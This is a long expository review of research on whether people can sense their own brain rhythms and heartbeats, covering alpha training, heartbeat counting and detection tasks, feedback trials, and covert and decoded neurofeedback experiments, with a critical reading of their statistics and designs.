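The advantage was probably smaller than Frederick and colleagues reported. They compared the 56.4% average with the 44.0% baseline and put the gain at more than 12 percentage points. But the 56.4% comes from all 22 people who completed a third session, while the 44.0% comes from the last 13 people to join the experiment, only nine of whom completed three sessions. Those 13 scored lower. Nine of their 31 sessions averaged 60.9%, eleven averaged 39.5%, and the other eleven did not differ significantly from 50%. Their overall average must therefore have been around 50%, roughly six points above the baseline.

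The advantage also varied between sessions. In the nine best sessions, people scored 12 points more than random pressing would have given them. In the eleven worst, they scored 39.5%, close to the 38.0% expected from random pressing.

The count of 19 sessions also depends on fairly lenient tests. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and so require weaker evidence than the usual two-tailed tests. They also treated each session's baseline as exact, although it was estimated from about 20 minutes of changing alpha. One session they counted as significantly above 50% had a score of just 52.7%. Trainees had to wait two seconds between presses, so they could make at most 600 in 20 minutes, and even then that score would not be significant. Perhaps a session counted if the trainee passed in only one of its two ten-minute blocks. With a test on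 each block and another on the whole session, chance could produce four or five successes in 31 sessions instead of one or two. That is still far fewer than 19, so it seems safe to conclude that many trainees were not pressing at random.

### Knowing that an attempt has worked

People can choose good moments to press without sensing their alpha, most simply by waiting. Just after a correct press, alpha is in the wrong half of its range for the next trial, and the baseline leaves out only the first two seconds of this period. A trainee who always waited a little longer than that would avoid the worst moments and beat the baseline.

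Frederick and colleagues looked for this in the successful sessions and found that quick answers were as accurate as slow ones. Waiting therefore probably doesn't explain most of the advantage, but the test was not very sensitive. The quickest answers in the test came 2.1 to 5 seconds after the previous press. In sessions with scores above 50%, alpha took on average only 2.5 to 3 seconds to cross into the correct half, so many of the "quick" answers came after the change.

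A more serious possibility is that people know when their attempt has succeeded. Suppose a trainee hears "low trial" and tries to picture a face. For the first four seconds they can't picture it, and alpha is in the low half 28% of the time. Then the face appears, and for the next four seconds alpha is low 60% of the time. Random presses over the whole eight seconds would score 44%. If the trainee always waits for the face to appear before pressing, they will score 60%, which is 16 points above that baseline, even though they noticed only the imagined face and not their alpha.

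The result therefore counts against the version of the effort account in which people know only what they are trying to do, but not against a broader version in which they also know when a mental act has succeeded. For example, they might know that a picture has formed or that their inner speech has stopped. Frederick and colleagues are right that this is more than knowledge of effort, but it needn't involve any sensation produced by alpha.

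Frederick and colleagues take the strength of alpha at each press as further evidence of sensing. When people pressed correctly, alpha was more often in the lowest tenth of its recent range than just below the middle on low trials, and more often in the highest tenth than just above the middle on high trials. This resembles the 2012 finding that extreme alpha is easier to judge. But someone who presses when a picture is clearest may also press when alpha is lowest, so knowledge of success could produce the same result.

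The wrong answers are harder to explain as errors of sensing. A person judging weights by hand will sometimes mistake a slightly heavy one for a light one, but rarely a very heavy one. But trainees in the 2019 experiment were as likely to press "low" when alpha was very high as when it was just above the middle. Frederick and colleagues call this mysterious. They suggest that trainees may be searching for a different remembered pattern on each kind of trial, and so fail to recognise on a high trial the low state they had just identified on a low one.

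A simpler explanation is that trainees succeed on some trials and guess on others. When an attempt works, alpha moves far into the required half and the trainee presses. Otherwise, the trainee eventually presses anyway, and alpha could be anywhere. Correct answers would then cluster at the extremes, while errors would be spread evenly. This would happen whether trainees pressed on successful trials because they sensed alpha or because they noticed that a picture had formed, so we can't use the pattern of errors to tell which they did.

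An experimenter could try to separate these two possibilities by interrupting trainees at random moments and asking whether their alpha is high, and also how clear their mental picture is or how quiet their inner speech is. If their answers about alpha were no more accurate than predictions made from their other answers, there would be no reason to think that they sense anything beyond their imagery and inner speech. If the answers about alpha were more accurate, trainees would have to be using some further sign of alpha, though it might be as ordinary as tension around the eyes.

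## Heartbeat training: feeling the heart or estimating its rate

Most people have felt their heart beat, for instance after running for a bus, but many feel nothing when they sit still. The heart is an easier target for training than a brain rhythm because a heartbeat can produce a sensation, and the question is whether practice can make people notice it at rest. But the heart beats at a fairly steady rate, so people can seem to feel it when they have only learned or guessed that rate.

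### Counting heartbeats

In the heartbeat counting task, which psychologists have used since the late 1970s, a person sits quietly and silently counts their heartbeats from one signal to the next, without touching their wrist or neck. The intervals typically last 25, 35 and 45 seconds, but the experimenter doesn't say so. A recording of the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) or a pulse sensor provides the true count. The score for each interval is

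score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

and the experimenter averages it across the intervals. A perfect count scores 1, and someone who reports no heartbeats scores 0.

Suppose a person feels no heartbeats but once saw a resting rate of 70 on a fitness watch. Their heart is now beating 72 times a minute, which makes 30, 42 and 54 beats in the three intervals. If they judge the time well and report 29, 41 and 52, they score 0.97. Few people judge time that well. In *Contribution of Time Estimation and Knowledge to Heartbeat Counting Task Performance*, Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues found that people counted an average of about 48 seconds in a minute. At that rate, the same person would report 23, 33 and 42 heartbeats and still score 0.78. Someone who clearly felt half of their heartbeats and reported only those would score 0.50.

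Desmedt and colleagues point out that comparing how well people judge time with how well they score at heartbeat counting can't show whether they are estimating. Someone who just counts seconds perfectly will score 1 if their heart beats 60 times a minute but only 0.75 if it beats 80 times. Earlier researchers had made this comparison, mostly found little link, and took that as a sign that people were not estimating. The better test is whether people who count more seconds also report more heartbeats.

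The number of heartbeats people report does rise with their estimates of time and of their own heart rate, although the link weakens when the experimenter forbids guessing and can disappear if the instructions are strict enough. In one of the two data sets that Desmedt and colleagues analysed, 120 students first did the task under the original instructions, which simply ask people to count their heartbeats. Students who counted more seconds in a separate task tended to report more heartbeats (a correlation of 0.41), as did those who believed their resting heart rate was higher (0.27). They then repeated the task under instructions to report only beats they really felt, even if that meant reporting none. Both correlations nearly disappeared, and the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. The students now reported 22 beats a minute instead of 47, although their hearts still beat about 75 times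 a minute. In the other data set, the experimenters told 194 people less insistently not to count seconds or guess, and a weak correlation between seconds and heartbeats remained (0.19).

Strict instructions create another problem, because a cautious person may leave out every beat they are unsure of. The score, unlike d′ in other tasks, can't separate the ability to feel heartbeats from the willingness to report them. Nearly everyone reports too few beats, so the score is roughly the reported number divided by the true number, and people differ much more in how many beats they report than in how fast their hearts beat. Legrand, Nikolova and colleagues report in *Measuring the Accuracy and Precision of Interoceptive Beliefs* that researchers can predict scores under strict instructions almost perfectly without recording the heart.

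### Matching tones to the heart

In the version of the heartbeat detection task that Whitehead and colleagues published in 1977, a person hears a series of tones, each triggered by a sharp spike in the ECG that marks the contraction of the heart's main chambers. The tones follow the spike by 200 to 300 milliseconds in some series, about when most people feel the beat, and by about 500 milliseconds in others. After each series, the person says whether the tones were in time with their heart. Both kinds of series run at exactly the heart's own rate, so someone who knows only the rate has to guess.

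Some people who can feel their heart still fail this task, because not everyone feels the beat at the same moment. Palmer, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Cardiac Phase‐Linked Perception of Heartbeats*, review findings in which the preferred delay ranged from 0 to 400 milliseconds, and some people judged the late tones to be in time with their heartbeat. Those people would answer consistently but score below chance. Someone who feels the beat midway between the two tones would find both equally mistimed and guess. In a 1993 comparison, 33% of people did better than chance with two delays to judge, and 50% to 54% did with methods that offered more delays.

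Palmer and colleagues used a newer test, the Phase Adjustment Task, which doesn't require researchers to assume when people feel the beat. A person covers a phone's camera with a finger so the phone can measure their pulse, and hears tones at the same rate as their heartbeat but out of step with it. They turn a dial on the screen until the tones seem to match their heartbeat. The starting point is random on each of 20 trials, so only someone who perceives the beat should consistently choose the same timing relative to it. Of 526 people, 76 (14%) did so. Sixteen of those 76 were consistent only when the researchers measured the timing as a fraction of the time between beats instead of in milliseconds. Tests with fixed delays would probably miss such people whenever their heart rate changed.

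Between one seventh and one half of people can feel their heart at rest, depending on the test. At least half cannot, so there is plenty of room for training to help.

### What feedback teaches

People count their heartbeats more accurately after seeing or hearing a signal that tracks their heartbeat. In 2015, Christopher Ring, Jasper Brener and colleagues tested two explanations. Feedback might teach people to feel their heartbeats, as Brener's awareness theory from the 1970s would suggest, or it might only tell them how fast their heart beats.

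Ring and colleagues had people count their heartbeats in different postures and after exercise, before and after a period of feedback. Immediate feedback marked each contraction of the heart, so people could attend to whatever they felt at that moment. Delayed feedback ran at the same rate but did not coincide with the contractions, so people could learn how fast their heart was beating but got no help in finding the sensation. Both kinds improved counting by similar amounts, although immediate feedback should have worked better if people had been learning to feel their heart. Ring and colleagues concluded that people improved because they knew their heart rate, and that the counting task is not a valid test of heartbeat perception.

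The experiment shows that knowledge of heart rate is enough to produce the improvement in counting, so a better count after feedback is not, on its own, evidence that anyone feels more than before. A few people may still have learned to feel something, because a large gain in knowledge could hide a small gain in perception.

Experiments with false feedback support the same conclusion. *How Might Interoceptive Accuracy Training Work?* (Murphy and Bird, 2025) cites several in which telling people the wrong heart rate had a large effect on their counting scores. This would be strange if people were counting sensations, since the sensations would have stayed the same.

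Legrand and colleagues tested how well people can judge their heart rate without training. They had 218 people attend to their heart and then judge whether a series of tones was faster or slower than their heartbeat. At rest, people underestimated their heart rate by about seven beats a minute on average. They were also less precise than when they made the same judgment about sounds, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The results were the same when 192 of them came back about seven weeks later.

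Someone with a perfect sense of time who believed their heart rate was seven beats a minute lower than it is would still score about 0.9 on the counting task. Untrained people do much worse, perhaps because some of them count seconds instead of using their belief about their heart rate. In Desmedt and colleagues' data, students given the original instructions reported an average of 47 heartbeats a minute, and when the same students were asked to count seconds, they counted an average of 48 a minute. The match may be a coincidence, but a person who was counting seconds would improve their score a lot after watching a signal that showed their heart beating faster than that.

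Beliefs also affect what people report from one moment to the next. In *Heart is deceitful above all things* (Parrotta, Bach and colleagues, 2024), 25 people tapped a key in time with their heartbeat while they waited for an electric shock to the wrist. A picture of knives signalled a painful shock, and a picture of flowers a mild one. Twenty-four of the 25 believed that the heart speeds up under threat. The group's tapping sped up more when they saw the knives than when they saw the flowers, but their hearts did not. A second group of 24 people, who counted silently instead of tapping, showed the same effect. For a third group, who tapped along with a pulsing light, the threat made no difference.

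The researchers call this an illusion of a faster heart. They also analysed the taps with signal detection theory and found that d′ was about 1.3 whichever picture people saw, so the threat did not change how well taps matched heartbeats. Instead, people needed less evidence before they tapped. They may have seemed to feel extra beats, or they may just have been readier to press the key. Either way, an expectation changed the report without any change in the heart.

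### Trials of heartbeat training

Most recent trials use a 20-minute exercise that is more demanding than watching a signal. The trainee presses a button after two, three or four heartbeats. In the first half of each block, a heart symbol on the screen pulses 200 milliseconds after each spike in the ECG. In the second half, the trainee does the task without the symbol. After every press, the trainee sees a tick or a cross.

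Meyerholz and colleagues reported in 2019 that this exercise improved heartbeat counting by 1.21 standard deviations, a large effect. It worked better than mindfulness practice, waiting, or feedback that was not tied to the person's heartbeats. The last comparison is evidence against Ring and colleagues only if people could learn just as much about their own heart rate from the other feedback. Otherwise, the difference could come from knowing that rate rather than feeling the heartbeats.

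Rominger, Graßmann and colleagues (2021), in *Does contingent biofeedback improve cardiac interoception?*, repeated the training but used a test on which knowing one's heart rate doesn't help. They preregistered the study and randomly assigned 93 people to the training, slow breathing or a nature documentary. Before and after, everyone did 40 trials of the detection task, with delays of 230 and 540 milliseconds.

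| Group | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat training | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Slow breathing | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Nature documentary | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The trained group improved slightly less than the people who watched the film. Confidence ratings became a little better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in all three groups, so this was probably an effect of taking the test twice.

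The researchers calculated that the trained group's result is about 20 million times more likely if the training does nothing than if it has an effect as large as the 1.21 that Meyerholz and colleagues found. That comparison is a little unfair, because Meyerholz and colleagues used a different test. A moderate benefit also remains possible, since the plausible range for the trained group runs from a small loss to a gain of half a standard deviation. Still, the result fits a 1999 finding by Phillips and colleagues that false feedback changed counting scores but not detection scores.

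The trainees got better at the exercise itself. They pressed at the right time in 55% of trials in the first block and 66% in the third. They were right 76% of the time with the symbol on the screen and 45% of the time without it. A press counted as correct if it came 200 to 450 milliseconds after the last heartbeat. At the trainees' average heart rate, that window covers about 30% of the time between beats, so even without the symbol they did better than they would have by pressing at random.

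They may have managed this without feeling their heartbeats. The pauses between trials lasted a set number of heartbeats, which suggests that each trial began on a heartbeat. A trainee who had just been watching the symbol would know roughly how long three beats take and could time the press from the start of the trial. If trainees had been learning to feel their hearts, those who did best in training should have improved most on the detection task, but Rominger and colleagues found no such relationship.

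In 2022 Schillings and colleagues at Ulm University tested whether more training would help. Twenty people did the same exercise once a week for three weeks while another 20 watched documentaries. After the first session, the trained group's counting score had risen from 0.68 to 0.78, and the other group's had fallen from 0.63 to 0.58. But the benefit didn't last. The trained group improved no faster than the controls on tests given before each new session and a week after the last one, and training never made people more confident in their counts. A rhythm picked up from the screen might well fade within a week, but so might a newly sharpened sensation.

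These participants had been told to count only the beats they were sure of feeling, yet they scored around 0.65 at the start, more than twice what the Belgian students scored under a similar rule. Forbidding guesses evidently affects people differently, so we can't assume that a strict instruction makes the counting task a test of perception.

Some evidence favours training. In a 1990 experiment, Schandry and Weitkunat had people press a button whenever they noticed a heartbeat and played a tone after each correct press. People's scores on the detection task went up. The largest clinical test is Quadt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2021), *Interoceptive training to target anxiety in autistic adults (ADIE)*. In ADIE, people practise heartbeat tasks with feedback and do exercise that makes the heart easier to feel. The trial randomly assigned 121 autistic adults to ADIE or another active therapy,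 according to *I'm Trying to Reach Out, I'm Trying to Find My People*, which reused its baseline data. Anxiety fell after ADIE, and a larger share of people met the criteria for recovery than in the control group, where 16% did.

The trial is better evidence that the therapy helps with anxiety than that it sharpens perception. Trainees practised the detection task with feedback, so they could have learned which answers were scored as correct, and they also received therapeutic materials. A later preprint, *A hierarchical Bayesian model reveals increased precision weighting for afferent cardiac signals*, found that similar training improved scores on two heartbeat tasks and reduced anxiety in people with milder symptoms. But Murphy and Bird note that the people whose scores improved most were not the ones whose anxiety fell most, so the therapy may have worked in some other way.

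Newer trials have not settled the matter. *Interoceptive training enhances emotional awareness and body image perception*, a 2025 preprint, reports that people detected their heartbeats better after five days of biofeedback. *Real-time fMRI neurofeedback boosts heartbeat perception by modulating insula activation pattern* (2025) instead used feedback about the insula, a brain region that responds to signals from inside the body. Fifty-four people lay in a scanner and received real or sham feedback on how closely their insula activity resembled the pattern for attending to the heart rather than to something visual. When tested afterwards outside the scanner, the group given real feedback had improved in heartbeat accuracy by about half a standard deviation, while the sham group had not improved. The feedback contained no information about how fast people's hearts beat, but the training may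 have taught them to concentrate better on their bodies, which could help with a heartbeat test even if the sensations were no clearer.

Researchers still use heartbeat counting to measure the effects of training. Two examples are *StudiCare Mindfulness* (2026), a randomised trial of an online course for students, and *Physiological correlates of interoception and the effect of heart rate variability biofeedback* (2026). The biofeedback paper calls its test a "heartbeat detection task", but participants silently counted beats and received the usual counting score.

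### Seven ways to a higher score

Murphy and Bird list seven things that could happen to a trainee whose score goes up:

- They come to perceive heartbeats that they couldn't perceive before. Attention can make a faint signal perceptible, and feedback may show people when to attend or what kind of sensation to attend to.
- They felt something all along but didn't know that it was their heart, or confused it with their breathing. Feedback teaches them which sensation is the heartbeat.
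- They learn to make the heartbeat stronger, for example by holding their breath or tensing their muscles.
- They learn what the test counts as correct. Someone who feels the beat late, near the 500-millisecond tone, finds out that they should call the earlier tone "in time".
- They learn their heart rate and use it to estimate a count.
- They improve at something else that the test requires, such as sustaining attention or comparing events in two senses. In an experiment by Knapp, Ring and Brener from 1997, the ability to judge whether things like lights and tones coincided explained almost 25% of the variation in heartbeat detection.
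- They become less anxious about attending to their heart. This may help them concentrate, and it also slows the heart. At an extreme rate of 200 beats a minute, a tone 500 milliseconds after one beat comes 200 milliseconds after the next, so the two kinds of tone would be impossible to tell apart.

Murphy and Bird regard only the first of these as a real increase in interoceptive accuracy. They compare making the heartbeat stronger to a short-sighted person moving closer to a sign, whereas training is meant to provide a pair of glasses.

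The hardest case is the person who learns to recognise a sensation they already had, which is the kind of learning awareness theory describes. Murphy and Bird don't count it as better perception, because the person felt the beat before. It isn't obviously better introspection either. Someone who used to notice a flutter in their chest and now knows it is their heart has learned what causes the sensation, but they could already have reported it.

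Two tests could show whether a trainee lacked the sensation or only failed to recognise it. The first is to explain what heartbeats are like, how often they come and how long they last, without any training. This should help people who had the sensation all along, but not people who felt nothing. The second is to use high tones at one delay and low tones at the other in the detection task. A person who performs at chance and later learns what a heartbeat feels like may then realise, looking back, that their heart had been beating with the high tones.

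To rule out the other explanations, Murphy and Bird propose an experiment with five groups:

| Group | What people do | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Practise one heartbeat test with feedback | |
| Practice only | Take the same test without feedback | Familiarity with the test |
| Control training | Practise a matched task that doesn't involve the heart | Attention, timing and other general skills |
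| Exposure | Attend to their heartbeats with no task or feedback | Reduced anxiety |
| Education | Learn facts about heartbeats | Recognition of an existing sensation |

Everyone would take two valid heartbeat tests and two control tasks built in the same way, before and after training. The feedback group would train on only one of the heartbeat tests, so the other would test whether any improvement transferred. Researchers would also record heart rate, blood pressure and similar measures, in case trainees were changing the signal. Murphy and Bird would conclude that people had probably come to perceive their heartbeats better only if the feedback group improved more than every other group on both heartbeat tests and changes in the heart couldn't explain it.

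None of the trials above comes close to this. Rominger and colleagues included a transfer test and a group that watched a film, so their negative result is more informative than most of the positive ones. But their transfer test was a detection task with two fixed delays, so a trainee who had learned to feel a beat midway between them would have shown no improvement. The Phase Adjustment Task, which Murphy and Bird prefer, would not have this problem.

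### Feeling the heart through the chest

Murphy and Bird doubt that anyone could stay focused on the brief moment of each heartbeat for long. If training does improve perception, they think it more likely that people learn to attend to the touch sensations a heartbeat produces. But some researchers would not call that interoception. When the heart knocks against the chest wall or the pulse stretches the skin, a person feels it with the same sense that registers a tap from outside.

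Sahib Khalsa, David Rudrauf and colleagues at the University of Iowa showed in 2009 that this route exists and is not the only one. They tested a patient called Roger, who had lost nearly all of the insula on both sides of his brain to an infection in 1980. He had also lost the anterior cingulate cortex, another region that scientists had thought essential for feeling the heart, but the part of his brain that handles touch was intact. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals second pathway to feeling your heartbeat* (2009), the researchers injected Roger and 11 healthy men of similar age with synthetic adrenaline, which raised their heart rates by about 25 beats a minute. Each man turned a dial to show how strongly he felt his heart from moment to moment. Roger's sensations grew with the dose, as the other men's did, but his were delayed.

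The researchers then numbed the patch of skin where each man felt his heartbeat most strongly and repeated the injections. Roger's heart sped up as before, but he no longer felt it. The healthy men still felt theirs just as well. The researchers concluded that people feel their heartbeat through two pathways, one from the skin to the touch areas of the brain and a deeper one that depends on regions such as the insula. Roger had only the skin pathway left, so numbing his skin cut off the sensation.

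Roger presumably knew that the injections made his heart race, but that alone wouldn't explain why numbing his chest changed how he turned the dial. Expectation could explain the change only if he also expected the anaesthetic to work.

One patient can't show how much each pathway matters in healthy people, and the drug made everyone's heart pound. At rest, the heart beats less forcefully against the chest, and the insula may matter more. *Disentangling interoception* (2015) describes a patient with insula damage who was poor at sensing heartbeats but processed external signals normally.

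The psychologist Blas Couto and colleagues studied a patient, known as C.S., who had a mechanical pump on his abdomen to assist his heart. The pump's rhythm did not match his heartbeat. According to The Psychologist, when the researchers asked C.S. to tap in time with his heart, he tapped in time with the pump.

Whether the skin pathway counts as interoception depends partly on the definition, and researchers already exclude some touch cues in practice. They forbid people to take their own pulse, since a finger on the wrist works equally well on somebody else. In the 2026 biofeedback study, researchers also removed the blood pressure cuff before people counted, because a cuff makes the pulse easier to feel. But researchers can't stop people from feeling the heart beat against the chest wall, and if Murphy and Bird are right about touch, a definition that excluded the skin pathway would also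 exclude the most plausible way for training to work.

The pathway matters less for introspection, because both pathways produce a sensation that a person can report without knowing how it reached the brain. C.S.'s report "I feel a beat" may have been accurate about what he experienced, and an ECG could show only that he was wrong about his heart.

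## Learning to use a signal without being able to report it

In the alpha and heartbeat experiments, the trainees knew what they were supposed to notice, even when they couldn't say how they noticed it. Other researchers have kept the signal secret and tested whether people learn to respond to it anyway. If they do, information about a person's own body or brain can guide their choices even though they can't report it.

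### A twitch too small to notice

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*, Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) put electrodes on people's left hands to record muscle activity and played them music with a loud hum on top. Whenever the recording showed a thumb twitch too small to see, the experimenter switched the hum off for 15 seconds, or postponed its return if it was already off.

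Twelve people gave usable recordings, in four groups of three. The experimenters told one group only that the study was about how noise affects tension in the body. All three twitched more and more often over the hour, and afterwards they still believed that they had no influence over the hum. Knowing more did not help much. Two of the three people who knew that the response was a tiny thumb twitch spent the hour making deliberate twitches, which were too large to count. One person who knew only that some invisible response would work was sure that it was a sequence of slight rowing movements with both hands, wriggles of the ankles, a shift of the jaw and a breath out.

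These people learned to make a response without noticing it. In *Proprioceptive Discrimination of a Covert Operant without Its Observation by the Subject*, Hefferline and Perera (1963) then tested whether an unnoticed twitch could also act as a signal. A person heard a short tone after each twitch of the left thumb and earned two cents for pressing a key with the right index finger. The experimenters later delayed the tone by up to two seconds to see whether a muscle in the right forearm would move before it sounded. In the seventh session, they faded the tone out over 20 presentations. The man whose results they published still pressed the key within two seconds of his twitches almost as often as before.

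The sample was only eight people. The first five got only as far as slight forearm movements, and three who trained for longer pressed the key. Many matches would also have occurred by chance. The twitches and the forearm movements each came about once every six seconds, so if they had been unrelated, a movement would have followed about 28% of twitches within two seconds. The experimenters allowed for this by measuring the matches before training, and they saw a striking increase. But the twitch may have become the first part of the key press instead of a signal for it. When a forearm movement came soon after a twitch, the tone and the chance to earn money came sooner too, which would encourage a habit of moving both hands in quick succession.

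The man was not exactly unaware of the signal either. When asked at the end why he had kept pressing, he said that he "still heard" the tone. Something in his experience followed the twitch, but he was wrong about what it was, much as the patient C.S. mistook the beat of his pump for his heartbeat. The last two sessions are a better example of a response without a report. The experimenters gave no tones and no money, and the man pressed the key, and believed he heard the tone, no more than four or five times an hour, but his forearm still stirred after a large share of his twitches.

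### Rewarding a pattern in the brain

Decoded neurofeedback applies the method of the 1959 experiment to the brain. Researchers reward a pattern of brain activity without telling the person what the pattern is. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) used this method to change how confident people felt.

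They began by training a decoder. People lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. They watched a cloud of moving dots, said whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. For each person, a program then found the set of voxels that best separated confident trials from unconfident ones, and gave each voxel a weight. The decoder adds up the weighted activity and turns the sum into a probability:

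f = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activity levels of the voxels, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and w₀ is a constant. If f is 0, the activity looks equally like high and low confidence, and p is 0.5. If f is 2, p is 0.88, and the activity looks much more like high confidence than low confidence.

On each training trial, people spent six seconds trying to change their brain activity, then rested for six seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow. They then saw a grey disc inside a larger circle. The size of the disc was proportional to p, or to 1 − p when the target was low confidence, averaged over four regions at the front and side of the brain. People did this about 160 times a day, for two days with each target, and could earn up to 3,000 yen a day depending on the average size of the disc.

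The researchers told participants to make the disc as large as possible and gave no advice on how to do it. Ros, Baars and colleagues (2014), in *Tuning pathological brain oscillations with neurofeedback*, point out that neurofeedback generally uses a conscious signal to train an unconscious process. Here, participants could see the disc but were not told what it meant. When the researchers asked them what they had been doing, nobody mentioned confidence. One said they had been counting, another concentrating on the disc, and another thinking about food.

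Ten people completed the four sessions. They took a test with moving dots before and after each pair of days. Confidence rose in nine of the ten after high-confidence training and fell in seven of the ten after low-confidence training, but the share of correct answers did not change. In the first week, high-confidence training raised confidence ratings by about 0.4 of a point on the four-point scale.

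The evidence for an increase is much better than the evidence for a decrease. If each person's change were a coin toss, at least nine of the ten would change in the expected direction only 1% of the time, but at least seven would 17% of the time. The researchers' test of the decrease just reached significance (p = 0.047). The test was one-tailed, and they had first multiplied the second week's changes by about 2.6 to make up for a weaker effect that week. The experimenter also knew each person's target, which was avoidable. *Conducting Decoded Neurofeedback Studies* explains that nobody has to give participants a strategy, so the staff can be unaware of the target too. The researchers had also dropped people whose confidence they could not decode well enough, so the ten were a selected group. Even among people who do train, researchers don't understand well why some learn and others struggle,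 according to *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*.

The increase in confidence came mostly from trials on which people were wrong. High-confidence training therefore reduced their metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence ratings tracked their accuracy. They did not know why they felt more confident, and the reason had nothing to do with how well they saw the dots.

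Later researchers used the method to attach a meaning to a symbol. In *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior*, they rewarded participants for producing the brain pattern that goes with seeing a dog, and paired that pattern with Japanese characters the participants could not read. The participants did not know what the pattern represented.

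The reward can strengthen whatever happened to produce the brain pattern, just as the silence strengthened the thumb twitch, so none of this requires a person to detect the pattern. To test whether people can use a hidden brain state, an experimenter has to make the right action depend on which state they are in.

### Betting on one's own brain state

Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, did this with 18 people. They first trained a decoder on each person to tell the brain activity that goes with leftward motion from the activity that goes with rightward motion. For nine people it used the visual cortex and for nine the prefrontal cortex. A week later, each trial went as follows:

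1. The screen was blank for six seconds. The decoder classified the person's brain activity in this period as "left" or "right".
2. Dots moved at random for eight seconds, with no overall direction.
3. The person said whether the dots seemed to move left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.
4. The person chose between two options, A and B, and saw whether they had won 30 yen.

The decoder's classification determined which option was better. After a "left" state, A might win 80% of the time and B 20%, with the odds reversed after a "right" state. Participants saw no motion during the blank period, so "left" and "right" were just labels for two classes of spontaneous activity. The researchers told them only to learn which choices would earn the most. Participants had to choose at least 12 seconds after the brain state that determined the better option.

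People chose the better option 52.4% of the time in the first session, which was not significantly above chance, and 53.9% in the second, which was (p = 0.003). The improvement between the two sessions was not significant. The part of the brain the decoder used made no clear difference. In a third session, the dots gradually began to move in the direction the decoder had read from the brain. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule, and the rate of better choices rose to 71.2%.

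The skill in the second session was very small. Over about 134 trials, someone guessing would win 67 times on average, and someone picking the better option 53.9% of the time would win about 72 times. The five extra wins are worth about 150 yen, or roughly a dollar. If people were equally good at both states, their d′ was about 0.2, lower than the 0.25 or so that Frederick's trainees reached in discrimination training.

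With an effect this small, people might have succeeded without using the brain state at all. They could have repeated a choice that had just won and switched after a loss, which works if brain states tend to last from one trial to the next. This is the same weakness as the timing cue in alpha training. Cortese and colleagues calculated what each person would have scored with this rule. It could explain the results of the first session, but in the second session people scored significantly higher than the rule would have.

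Another way would be to learn which option wins more often overall. For most people the decoder produced one label more often than the other, and for 17 of the 18 it was the same label in both sessions, so one option was better on average. People with a stronger imbalance did not score higher, although 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The researchers also compared two models of how people learned. In one, people learned the value of A and B separately for each brain state, with some errors about which state they were in. In the other, they learned only the overall value of A and B. The first model fitted the second session better for 14 of the 18 people. Its average advantage was about two points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complicated models. That is slight evidence for one person, but the advantages added up to 36 points across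 the group. Brain states probably had a weak influence on people's choices.

Cortese and colleagues call the learning unconscious in three respects. In questionnaires afterwards, people did not describe the rule they had followed in the first two sessions. They did not know their brain activity affected the task until the researchers told them. When they said which way the dots were moving, their answers matched the decoder's label no more often than expected by chance.

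The third test is weaker than it looks. People were asked about the dots, but nobody had told them that a feeling of leftward motion might be related to A and B. They earned nothing for answers that matched the label and never learned whether their answers did, whereas they saw the result of every bet. The two scores differed by only 2.6 percentage points. People whose answers about the dots matched the label more often also tended to bet better, though this correlation was not statistically significant.

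### What confidence had to do with it

The most surprising result was that, in the second session, people chose the better option more often when they had felt surer about the dots, by almost five percentage points for each step on the four-point confidence scale. The first session showed no such link. The dots had no overall direction, so people were rating their confidence in an answer that could not be right or wrong, yet their ratings in the second session carried some information about how well they were about to bet.

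Confidence was also higher when the brain state was clearer, meaning that the activity was further from the decoder's boundary between "left" and "right". People whose confidence had matched their accuracy more closely a week earlier, in a task where the dots really moved, placed better bets in the first two sessions. That correlation was 0.56, but with 18 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

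Confidence was no higher after a win than after a loss, so the link between confidence and choice wasn't simply a matter of people feeling surer after winning. The link also disappeared when the researchers gave new people the same sequences of trials, which were not connected to their own brain activity.

Cortese and colleagues suggest that a sense of confidence helps the brain search for the relevant pattern among very many irrelevant ones. They acknowledge that the confidence ratings may only reflect a search that has succeeded by other means. Their experiment can't settle this because they measured confidence but did not change it. Researchers could test it by using the 2016 neurofeedback method to raise people's confidence first, then seeing whether this changes how quickly they learn to bet.

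### Feedback that nobody recognises

People in the disc experiment knew that their brains controlled the disc. The 16 participants in *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity* (Ramot, Grossman and colleagues, 2016) did not know that their brains controlled anything. The researchers told them that the study would map the brain's response to rewards. Over five days, the participants lay in a scanner with their eyes closed and heard pleasant sounds, which earned them money, and unpleasant ones, which cost them money. They pressed a button to acknowledge each sound.

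In fact the sounds depended on two visual areas, one that responds most to faces and another that responds most to places. For about half the people, a pleasant sound meant that the face area was more active than the place area, and for the others it meant the reverse. Afterwards, 11 people thought the sounds had been random, four thought they might depend on their mood or how fast they pressed the button, and one suspected neurofeedback. The researchers then told them that two brain areas had controlled the sounds and offered five possibilities, such as imagery of faces or places, language, and movement. People did no better than chance at picking the right one.

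It is less certain that they had learned anything. Ten of the 16 heard more pleasant sounds than unpleasant ones, which the researchers count as success. But 16 coin tosses would produce ten or more heads 23% of the time, and the researchers agree that the number is not significant. Their case depends on rest periods without sounds. In the successful group, the balance between the two areas moved in the rewarded direction between the rest before training and the rest after it. In the other six people, it did not move significantly. But this doesn't show that the groups differed, because a real change can easily fail to reach significance in a group of six.

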